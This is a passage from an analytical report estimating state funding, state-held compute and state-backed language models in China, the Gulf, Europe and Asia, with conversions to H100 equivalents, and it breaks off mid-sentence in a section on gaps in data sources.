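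A secret Chinese frontier cluster would be more limited by chip supply than an American one. Chinese customers of all kinds owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. A cluster of the size calculated above would have needed all of them. Smuggled chips would raise the total. The PLA also has expertise, since its National University of Defense Technology built computers that twice ranked as the world's fastest. But even a cluster a fifth as large would have taken chips that China's own AI companies were struggling to get.

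The PLA is therefore very unlikely to have secretly trained a model that matches the American frontier, and less likely than the NSA to have done so. It almost certainly adapts company models, as the ChatBIT paper shows. This is easier for the PLA than using Mythos is for an American agency, because the PLA can use open-weight models without a company's agreement. Whether the PLA uses models in unmatched ways is much harder to judge. It has its own intercepted data and hacking units, but it doesn't publish its most sensitive tenders, so the published notices probably show its routine purchases better than its most advanced ones.

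## State money and state-held computing power in China

The Chinese state, including its army, relies mostly on companies for general-purpose models. But it is far more involved in the country's AI industry than the US government is in America's. It puts money into start-ups, owns telecoms carriers that run AI clusters and train models, and tells private companies which chips to use. Describing all this as a single national effort tends to make the state look stronger than it is. State money, state-held compute, state-owned developers and state direction of private companies need to be measured separately, because the state is strong in some of these areas and weak in others.

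### How a guidance fund passes money on

A government guidance fund is a state investment fund that steers public and private money into industries the government has chosen. National guidance funds rarely invest directly in companies. Wang describes a three-tier fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) that the planning agency and the finance ministry launched in 2025. The national fund puts money into three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong. The regional funds put money into smaller funds that buy shares in companies. Private venture capitalists usually manage these smaller funds. Other investors can join at each tier.

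Suppose the national fund puts 10 yuan into a regional fund and provincial governments add another 10. The regional fund puts its 20 yuan into a private manager's fund, which raises 30 more from companies. The manager can invest 50 yuan, of which the state supplied 40%. But adding up the capital of the three funds gives 80 yuan (10 + 20 + 50), because this counts the national fund's 10 yuan three times and the provinces' 10 yuan twice.

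Guidance funds had amassed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments by the end of 2024, according to Wang. This figure, the best-known total, is the registered capital of 2,178 funds. It may count some money more than once if the list includes both parent funds and the funds below them. It also includes funds for public-private infrastructure projects. Without those, the total is 6.44 trillion yuan, well short of the 10.39 trillion that the remaining funds had set out to raise.

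The money committed to a fund can also exceed what the fund has spent. Investors normally promise a sum and pay it in instalments as the managers find companies to back, and they may never pay all of it.

The 6.44 trillion yuan total covers every industry and about two decades. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related companies between 2000 and 2023. A quarter of that total is about 1.6 trillion yuan, or 80 billion a year over 20 years. The true average must be lower because this estimate counts all promised money as paid, though recent years may have been well above the average. "AI-related" is also a broad label, and only some of these companies train models.

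The National AI Industry Investment Fund is the state fund that targets AI most directly. Two ministries set it up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Part of that money came from the third phase of the Big Fund, the state chip fund, so adding the two funds together would again count some money twice.

State-owned capital supplied 82% of new venture fund contributions in 2024, but venture fundraising that year was the lowest in almost a decade. Foreign investors had largely left, and deals involving them fell from 54.8% of total deal value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023.

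The state's role looks much smaller when measured by the number of deals. In *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, Tng and George (2026) found government-linked investors in more than 140 of China's 1,013 AI deals in 2025, or about 14%. Before 2018, there were fewer than ten such deals a year. This share and the larger figure can both be right, because state money that passes through a private manager's fund looks like an ordinary venture investment in the deal records.

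Fund totals also leave out bank loans, and the state owns China's largest banks. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo noted that loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some major banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. Only a fraction of these loans can have gone to AI. But lending is probably a bigger channel for state money than the guidance funds in most years, and nobody seems to publish AI's share of it.

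Even venture funding can work like a loan. Wang found that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as listing on the stock market by a set date. About two-thirds of the time, the founder is personally liable.

### The state's stake in DeepSeek

In mid-2026 DeepSeek took money from outside investors, reportedly for the first time, and there was speculation that the Big Fund would lead the round. It didn't. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that the company raised around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion ($59.2 billion). The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own, more than anyone else. (PitchBook lists a $700 million DeepSeek deal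 in August 2025, which is hard to square with this being the first outside round.)

The state's part was tiny. In July, 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported from company registration records that the National AI Industry Investment Fund held about 0.28% of DeepSeek. At the reported valuation, that is worth:

$$0.0028 \times 400\text{ billion yuan} \approx 1.1\text{ billion yuan}$$

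This is about 2% of the money DeepSeek raised. A partnership of other investors held about 8.52% of DeepSeek. The internet company Tencent owned just over a third of the partnership, so its indirect stake was about 2.8%, ten times the state fund's. The battery maker CATL and the internet companies NetEase and JD.com were also members.

Some state money may have reached DeepSeek through the venture capital firms in the partnership. These firms held about 30% of the partnership, or 2.5% of DeepSeek. Even if state bodies had supplied 82% of the firms' money, that would add only about two percentage points to the state's stake, leaving it far below the 10% at which Huang and Véron start to class a company as mixed. The stake could matter more if it came with special rights, but the reports mention none.

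### Company spending is much larger

Alibaba's capital expenditure was 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (BOFIT, 2026), a review from the Bank of Finland's research institute. Tencent spent 53 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Alibaba spent 67.68 billion yuan in the same quarter (Lee, 2026, *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*), more than the entire capital of the National AI Industry Investment Fund. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, isn't listed on a stock exchange and doesn't publish comparable accounts, but press reports in late 2025 put its planned capital expenditure for 2026 at around 160 billion yuan.

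The state's main investors in AI infrastructure are its three telecoms carriers: China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Their combined capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was 117.5 billion yuan, including spending on phone masts, according to *三大运营商谋篇“词元经济”* (李, 2026), which uses figures from their half-year reports. Alibaba and Tencent together spent slightly more than that in three months.

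Only part of the carriers' budgets went to computing. China Mobile put 15.6 billion yuan into its computing network, and China Unicom put in 37% of its 24.1 billion yuan budget, or about 8.9 billion. China Telecom gave no amount, but its computing investment rose by 97%, and computing's share of its 32.4 billion yuan budget rose by 24.6 percentage points. If the budget hardly changed, computing must have taken about half of it, or 16 billion. The three companies' total would then be about 40 billion yuan ($6 billion).

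China Mobile could afford to spend more on computing. It declared an interim dividend of 54.4 billion yuan for the same six months, and about 38 billion of this will go to the state, which holds about 70% of the shares. That is more than twice what the company is putting into its computing network.

All the Chinese figures are small compared with the American ones. BOFIT cites an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did. Lee cites a lower ratio from Capital Group, an investment manager, which puts capital expenditure by major technology companies in 2025 at $425 billion in the United States and $57 billion in China, or 7.5 to one. Capital Group expects $791 billion and $118 billion in 2026, or 6.7 to one. The ratios probably differ because Rhodium counted only data centres, while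 technology companies' capital expenditure also includes things like offices and warehouses.

Stanford HAI counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. Adding 80 billion yuan ($12 billion) from state guidance funds to China's total would lower the ratio to about 12 to one, assuming the private count includes none of the same deals.

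### What the official compute figures amount to

China's industry ministry regularly publishes a national total for "intelligent computing", meaning computing power suited to AI, in exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflop is one quintillion operations per second. The total was 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and 2,185 at the end of June. By the end of September it was 2,592, up 146% in a year, and 52 sites had more than 10,000 AI chips each (Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026)).

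An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so one exaflop is equal to:

$$\frac{10^{18}}{989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1{,}011\text{ H100s}$$

The June total therefore comes to about 2.2 million H100e and the September total to about 2.6 million.

This assumes that the ministry counts 16-bit operations, which its announcements don't usually specify. China Mobile does specify 16 bits for its own total. The ministry has probably changed its method at some point. *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage*, from the German China research institute MERICS, gives the official target for 2025 as 105 EFLOPS. The 177% growth that the ministry reported for the year to June 2026 implies that China had about 790 EFLOPS by June 2025. That sevenfold margin suggests that the target used a more precise number format or a narrower definition, though builders may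 well have beaten the plan too.

Epoch AI's estimate is a partial check on the official total, and the two agree fairly well considering how differently they were made. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese customers had about a million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The official total was about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025 and 1,882 in March 2026, so steady growth would put it at about 1,400 in December, or 1.4 million H100e. Several differences help explain why the official figure is higher. Epoch AI counts at 8 bits, which lowers the score of many Chinese chips, and Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer it covers. The official total presumably also includes some smuggled chips.

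In the third quarter of 2026, China added about 407 EFLOPS of computing power, or 410,000 H100 equivalents, about a fifth of what Broadcom shipped for Google in the same quarter.

The ministry's new five-year plan for the sector targets 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That is about 9.9 million H100e, or roughly twice what Google owned at the end of 2025. Reaching it from the September total would take growth of only about 37% a year. At the third quarter's pace, China would get there in two years.

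### How much of the compute the state holds

The ministry doesn't publish a breakdown by owner, so the state's share has to be estimated from individual companies' figures. China Mobile reported 112.7 EFLOPS in its half-year results, according to 张 (2026), in *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%，算力业务成增长引擎，AIDC收入大增486%*. Its deputy general manager said "over 107" at a conference in July. China Telecom's general manager said in September that its Xirang platform manages over 118 EFLOPS, according to China Daily's *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (2026). China Unicom gave no total, so the table estimates one by assuming that the ratio of its compute to China Mobile's is the same as the ratio of their spending on computing. The shares are of the national total for June.

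| Carrier | EFLOPS | H100e (16-bit) | Share of China's total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 112.7 | 114,000 | 5.2% | Company total, possibly with some machines it doesn't own |
| China Telecom | 118 | 119,000 | 5.4% | Everything on its platform, including other providers' machines |
| China Unicom | About 64 | 65,000 | 2.9% | Estimate from spending |
| All three | About 295 | 298,000 | 13.5% | |

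The three carriers' own share is probably lower than 13.5%, because Xirang schedules work on other companies' chips as well as China Telecom's. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had more compute at the end of 2025 than this table lists for all three carriers combined.

City governments have also built computing centres, often through companies they own, and there seems to be no public total for these. MERICS describes a China Mobile centre with nearly 4,000 AI chips and a capacity of 1 EFLOPS. If a hundred cities each had a centre that size, they would add 100 EFLOPS, or 4.6% of the national total. Universities, state laboratories and the armed forces would add more. A fifth of China's AI compute seems a reasonable guess for the state's total share, and more than a third would be surprising.

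The carriers do better in the older cloud business. Together they have about 30% of China's market for public-cloud infrastructure, compared with 27.9% for Alibaba and 9.5% for Huawei, according to 虎嗅网's *流量生意到头了！移动、电信卖算力，有胜算吗？* (2026). But much of that market is ordinary servers and storage. At current spending, the carriers' share of AI compute is more likely to fall than rise, because the 40 billion yuan they spent in the first half of 2026 was about a tenth of what Capital Group's forecast implies for the big Chinese technology companies over six months.

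The carriers also rent data-centre space to other companies. China Mobile says its AI data centres have contracts for more than 7 gigawatts. Its own 114,000 H100e would need about 0.17 gigawatts if they were as efficient as H100s, and perhaps half a gigawatt if they were a third as efficient, so nearly all of the 7 gigawatts must be for customers' chips or unfinished sites. A state-owned company can own the building, the power supply and the network while a private company owns the chips and decides what to run on them.

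### Idle data centres and the 2 trillion yuan plan

Reports differ widely on how heavily China's AI data centres are used. The ministry put the utilisation rate of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4% in mid-2026, according to *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), and China Mobile reported a rate of over 90% for its own facilities. But Wang writes that many data centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity since the boom of 2023, and that developers have abandoned more than 100 projects.

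These figures can all be true. Average use would be 71.4% if centres with about 23% of capacity ran at 25% and the rest ran at 85%. Operators may also count a chip as used once a customer has rented it, even if the customer runs nothing on it.

In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China puts China's "cloud utilisation rate" at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies that keep their computing on their own premises. The figure therefore seems to measure how much organisations use the cloud, not how many chips are idle.

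Schaefer blames the waste largely on local governments, which raced to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers. The type of chip also matters. The carriers mostly use Chinese chips, but most AI software was written for Nvidia's CUDA system, and moving it to Chinese chips takes customers a lot of time and work. Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Tomás in *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* that the carriers' AI data centres are less well used than those of competitors with Nvidia chips, which is difficult to reconcile with China Mobile's 90% figure.

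The government's remedy is to connect the data centres so that a customer in Shanghai can use spare machines in Inner Mongolia. In April 2026 the leadership made a national computing network one of six priority networks, alongside water, electricity, telecoms, urban pipelines and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). A national platform already lists computing services from more than 200 providers. This gives the state some ability to direct work to machines it doesn't own.

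The state may soon own much more computing power. In June, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that government agencies were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, and that state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* adds that the carriers would link the sites into one grid by 2028, that Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, and that much of the money would come from government bonds.

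Spread evenly over five years, 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion a year ($59 billion). That is about five times what the three carriers now spend on computing, and half of what Capital Group expects the big Chinese technology companies to spend on everything in 2026. The carriers and the state would then account for about a third of the combined spending of all these groups, instead of a tenth. Yang thinks the plan could give the carriers a central role in an industry that private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent dominate, though at a heavy cost to the carriers.

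The money will be easier to find than the chips. Half of the $59 billion would buy about 840,000 H100e a year at the price of the hardware in xAI's Colossus, about $35,000 per H100e. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, all slower than an H100, and private companies want those chips too. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has little spare capacity on its most advanced production lines, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China. One of SMIC's two chief executives has warned that data centres could be built before there is demand for them and sit idle.

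The plan was still a draft when Lee wrote about it, after the companies had published their second-quarter results. It probably overlaps with the 3.8 trillion yuan that the industry ministry expects China to invest in information infrastructure by 2030, so the two sums shouldn't be added.

### The carriers' models

China Mobile and China Telecom both train their own language models. China Daily's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports China Mobile's claim that its Jiutian 35B ranks second in the world among lightweight models on international benchmark lists, but doesn't name the lists. The claim may be true of a narrow category, but on the broader Artificial Analysis index, China Mobile's best model was well below the best from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in autumn 2026, and roughly nine months behind Moonshot's Kimi.

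China Telecom's Xingchen models did no better on that index. MERICS notes that Xingchen, like the carriers' cloud services, mainly serves government bodies and state-owned companies. These customers value a state-owned supplier for security, which may give the carriers less reason to compete on quality.

The carriers also sell access to other developers' models. China Telecom's Token Hub offers more than 170, and China Unicom's platform offers 300. China Telecom's own AI agent had over 200,000 daily users in September, a small number for a company of its size. Selling access to private companies' models seems to be the more promising business, and it puts the carriers in a similar position to Amazon or Microsoft, though with far fewer chips.

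MERICS analyst Rebecca Arcesati argues that the carriers' models could worsen China's chip shortage by spreading scarce computing power over more developers. The amount of computing power involved is probably modest. But if the carriers' 298,000 H100e were all available for one purpose, they would be more useful to Moonshot or DeepSeek than to the carriers' own model teams.

### Directing private companies

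Beijing exercises its power over private developers mainly through chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the government told data centres in August 2025 to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. By November it had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded projects, and it reportedly ordered builders of sites that were less than 30% complete to remove any already installed.

These orders have changed what companies buy more than they have improved what companies can do. The authorities steered DeepSeek towards Huawei chips for training, but it eventually went back to Nvidia's. Chinese chip executives admit they are five to ten years behind the leading edge. Favouring domestic chips may build a Chinese industry over time, but for now it leaves developers with less compute.

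Only some of the central government's directions increase the state's own role. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the head of the agency that supervises companies owned by the central government told them to become key providers of AI computing. But the national five-year plan encourages the use of public cloud services, which Schaefer reads as an effort to move organisations onto large platforms such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners in state-funded projects.

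The Chinese state is clearly ahead of private companies on only one of the four measures, direction. It supplies most of the new money in venture funds, but companies invest far more in AI overall. The state holds perhaps a fifth of China's compute, and its best models are most of a year behind Moonshot's. The 2 trillion yuan plan could make the state a much larger owner of compute by 2030, if Chinese factories can make enough chips. The plan is less likely to close the gap in models, because the state-owned carriers already have enough chips to train better models than they do.

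## State-backed AI in the Gulf and other middle powers

Few countries outside the United States and China have companies like Alibaba and Tencent, which would buy a lot of AI chips whatever their government did. Elsewhere, the government often has to start AI projects itself. This is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI infrastructure or models that a government supports to depend less on foreign suppliers.

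Nvidia reported more than $30 billion in sales to state-backed AI projects for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, more than triple the year before, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Highlight Durable AI Infrastructure Demand*. Epoch AI estimates that such projects accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. At $35,000 per H100e, the price of the hardware in xAI's Colossus, $30 billion would buy about 860,000 H100e, nearly 20 times the capacity of the El Capitan supercomputer.

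Governments seem to own only a small part of state-backed AI projects. Epoch AI found that companies appear to own most of them. Nvidia applies the label "sovereign AI" to any investment that a government outside the United States supports or facilitates, so a private cloud company that built on public land or with a public loan could qualify.

Nvidia named the UK, France, the Netherlands, Canada and Singapore as the main contributors. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a database of 185 projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed government investment. Nvidia counts chips it has sold, while CNAS includes everything from announced plans to money already spent. The UAE has announced a very large campus, but its chips had not started running by mid-November 2026.

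### The United Arab Emirates

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns part of G42. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake also have stakes, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面's *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother, controls the company. In 2024 Mubadala and G42 set up MGX, an AI investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI and helped to fund Stargate, OpenAI's American data centre project, while G42 builds in the UAE.

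In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42 is building it and leasing out the site, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *OpenAI* in Baxtel's data centre directory. G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

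On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI still counted no running chips there. It projected 200 megawatts, or 253,000 H100e, for December and the full gigawatt, about 2 million H100e, for January 2028. The December estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest high-resolution satellite image dates from November 2025, and a similar Emirati data centre in Ajman is more than a year late. Even if it opens on schedule, the first phase would have about a sixth of the power of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1,246 megawatts.

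The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, has changed the plans for the campus. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that officials now want to spread the rest of the campus across the country, with air defences and some underground buildings. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Electricity is another constraint, since the full campus could draw power equal to as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

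The US government decides which chips can go to the Gulf. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, about 88,000 H100e, if they met security and reporting requirements (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the Commerce Department to publish those requirements.

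In July 2026 the department replaced much of this licensing with a list of approved buyers, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now import AI chips without a licence, but government-owned corporations can't unless they are on the list. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are the only Emirati companies on it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. American companies with operations in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI, are also on it, GDN Online reported.

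MGX isn't on the list, but the department intends to review its applications favourably. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the rule. MGX had earlier used a cryptocurrency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)).

G42 and Core42 have to become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper البيان, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that in July G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, and the deadline may help explain why. If G42, the UAE's national AI company, becomes a US company, it will be subject to US law even more directly than it is now.

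The new rule probably matters a great deal for the 2028 target. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. If G42 had to supply the whole cluster from its 100,000 chips a year, growing from 253,000 to 2 million H100 equivalents in 13 months would require chips about 16 times as fast as an H100, while Blackwells are about 2.5 times as fast.

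### Falcon and the university models

The UAE was training its own models before it had large clusters of its own. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest models available to download. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. Its later Falcon models have been much smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters in the 2025 series. MBZUAI, a public university, has since overtaken the institute with K2 Horizon, though that model is still most of a year or more behind the best models from private companies.

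The university built K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model, on Qwen, an open-weight model made by Alibaba. This is in tension with the chip deal, in which the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

Abu Dhabi also buys from OpenAI. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI had agreements on government services and energy, and was in talks with funds in the region about joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The shares could be profitable, but a minority stake wouldn't let the emirate decide which models OpenAI trains.

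### Saudi Arabia's announced and licensed chips

The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, whose business ranges from data centres to an Arabic-language model called ALLaM. Humain's announced plans are larger than G42's first phase. According to *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, they include about 600,000 Nvidia chips, AMD chips that could draw up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, and a data centre of roughly 500 megawatts with xAI as its first customer.

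The November 2025 licence covered up to 35,000 chips, less than 6% of the 600,000. Humain doesn't seem to have published how many have arrived, so the total so far could be anywhere from a small cluster to the full 88,000 H100e. The July 2026 rule didn't extend to Saudi Arabia.

### Europe, India, South Korea and Japan

The table compares state efforts elsewhere. The H100e figures are approximate conversions from published chip counts and include only the largest machines. The running column covers machines open by the end of 2025, except in South Korea, where it includes all the chips bought that year on the assumption that they are now installed.

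| Place | Public money | State-held H100e, running | State-backed H100e, announced | Leading state-backed model | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | About €10 billion for supercomputers and AI factories, 2021–27, plus €20 billion planned for gigafactories | 35,000 | Up to 1.25 million | EuroLLM, 22 billion parameters | Nvidia, AMD |
| United Kingdom | £500 million sovereign AI fund, plus research machines | 6,000 | 110,000 by 2030 | No large general model | Nvidia, Intel |
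| France | About €2.5 billion for AI | 2,000 | Alice Recoque supercomputer, size in H100e unclear | None from the state (Mistral is private) | Nvidia, AMD |
| Switzerland | About 100 million francs for the Alps computer | 11,000 | No comparable plan | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Nvidia |
| India | $1.1 billion | Very few | 58,000 subsidised chips, mostly in private hands | Sarvam, 105 billion parameters | Nvidia, Amazon |
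| South Korea | 1.46 trillion won for chips in 2025 | 28,000 | 125,000 | A.X K1, 519 billion parameters | Nvidia |
| Japan | 10 trillion yen for chips and AI to 2030 | 6,000 | FugakuNEXT, due around 2030 | LLM-jp, 172 billion parameters | Nvidia |

The running column adds up to about 88,000 H100e, roughly 0.5% of the 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025 and less than half of what Colossus had in March 2025. JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, accounts for more than a quarter of the total. Including smaller university clusters would raise the total, but it would probably still be a small share of the world's compute.

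The EU's AI factories give companies and researchers time on its public supercomputers. A gigafactory would have around 100,000 advanced chips. Under the European Commission's 2025 proposal, the EU would pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and member states would pay at least as much. Private investors could be left paying two-thirds, in which case many of the announced chips in the EU's row would belong largely to companies.

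Britain's £500 million fund backs AI start-ups, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it adds little to the state's own compute. India pays private providers to rent out chips at low prices, but its government platforms still run on Amazon's cloud, according to *$100B sovereign AI boom* by Sacra, a private research firm. Sacra also says Japan invested $41 billion for 11% of OpenAI, but the investor was SoftBank, a private company, so the stake gives the Japanese government nothing directly.

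South Korea has probably gone furthest in backing large models outside the United States and China. Its government pays several teams to build models from scratch and drops the weaker ones. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. A.X K1, from a team led by SK Telecom, survived. SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s, which it bought itself, according to CNAS. An H200 is as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so at 40% of peak speed the run took at most:

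$$1{,}536 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 73 \times 86{,}400 \times 0.4 \approx 7.7 \times 10^{24}\text{ operations}$$

That is about a sixty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Most governments attempt less than this. Of the 25 projects in CNAS's database that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. About 40% of all model projects train a model from scratch, and two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3 (CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026)).

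### Owner, anchor customer or host

In Germany, Switzerland and Britain, the state's main role is owning supercomputers. Public bodies own JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI and decide who gets time on them. This gives them the most control per chip, but science budgets keep the machines small, and academics use most of the computing time.

A government can instead act as an anchor customer, promising a company enough business to justify building. South Korea paid private cloud companies to buy and run most of its chips. The French armed forces have a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. According to CNAS, Abu Dhabi's government sponsors a "sovereign AI cloud" with a budget of $3.54 billion, which Oracle runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Those chips equal about 10,000 H100e and would cost roughly $350 million at Colossus's price per H100e.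 Perhaps a tenth of the budget pays for chips, and the rest presumably goes on software, staff and services, many of them from American companies.

In a hosting deal, the host supplies land, electricity and often capital, and a foreign company does most of the computing. Stargate UAE and Humain's planned data centre for xAI are the clearest examples. Hosting brings by far the most chips into a country, because the foreign company's customers help pay for them.

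Many governments combine these roles. According to Chatham House, Britain's AI plan divides compute into three tiers: publicly owned or allocated compute, private compute in Britain, and compute abroad through foreign partners.

### Capability or tenancy

Critics think most sovereign AI gives governments access that someone else can cut off. CNAS found that more than three-fifths of infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve an American company. It argues that building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies only moves the dependence to another layer, usually the chips. Nvidia has 92% of the market for this infrastructure (Einstein, 2026, *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index*).

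Some Americans make a similar case for hosting. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States should expand its total compute through partnerships in the Gulf to outscale China. On that view, Stargate UAE counts as American capability even though it is in the UAE.

Supporters reply that governments mostly want to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign company, and that they don't need a frontier model for this. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did better than Llama Scout, a 2025 model from Meta (CNAS). The comparison covers only one task and one fairly weak competitor, but the canton now has a tool that no foreign company can withdraw, and it can keep its documents on machines it trusts. If even the NSA could lose access to Mythos 5, a foreign ministry has good reason to worry about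 losing access too.

The supporters are right about local control, but their argument supports owning chips better than it supports training models, since Ticino could have run a stronger open-weight model on the same hardware. Training Apertus did give Switzerland people who know how to build a model. Whether that is worth the money depends on how likely a government thinks companies are to stop publishing their weights.

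The two sides also tend to talk about different periods. If the United States stopped exports tomorrow, JUPITER and Alps would keep running, and their owners would lose only replacements and technical support. That loss would matter more each year, because the world's stock of AI compute has been growing quickly. A government that owns its machines therefore has capability now but depends on its suppliers to keep up.

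If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE and the cluster reaches its full size, it will have about 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. OpenAI could withdraw its models, but it couldn't easily take the chips, and G42 could run open-weight models on them. That gives the UAE some bargaining power, but using it would probably end the supply of new chips.

How much the gap matters depends on the job. Translation, office work and public services can run well on a year-old model. Defending government networks with an older model is harder, because attackers may have newer ones and open-weight models lag further on cyber tasks. For that work, even a government with its own chips would probably want access to an American company's best model.

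## What the data sources miss

The figures for compute, money and people come from incomplete records, and some are too high while others are too low. The best-known figure, that governments and universities own about 15% of the computing power in AI supercomputers, is almost certainly too high. Chip sales suggest a share nearer 3%, though it could be several times larger.

### Lists and announcements

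Cloud companies rarely enter their machines in the Top500, and Chinese owners stopped doing so in 2022, presumably to avoid attention that could lead to US sanctions, according to Pilz and colleagues. At least one Chinese owner has since returned, with LineShine leading the list in November 2026. The list therefore exaggerates the position of governments, and for several years it especially exaggerated that of Western governments.

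Pilz and colleagues also searched news and company announcements, which overrepresents owners who publicise their chips. They estimate that their dataset includes 43% of Meta's Nvidia chips, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It covers 20% to 37% of the H100s and H200s Nvidia had made by the end of 2024, but under 4% of Google's TPUs. Nvidia's customers often announce their purchases, while Google had little reason to publicise TPUs it kept in its own data centres.

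Governments usually announce their machines. Suppose the researchers found half of the public sector's computing power and 10% to 20% of the world's. The true public share would then be:

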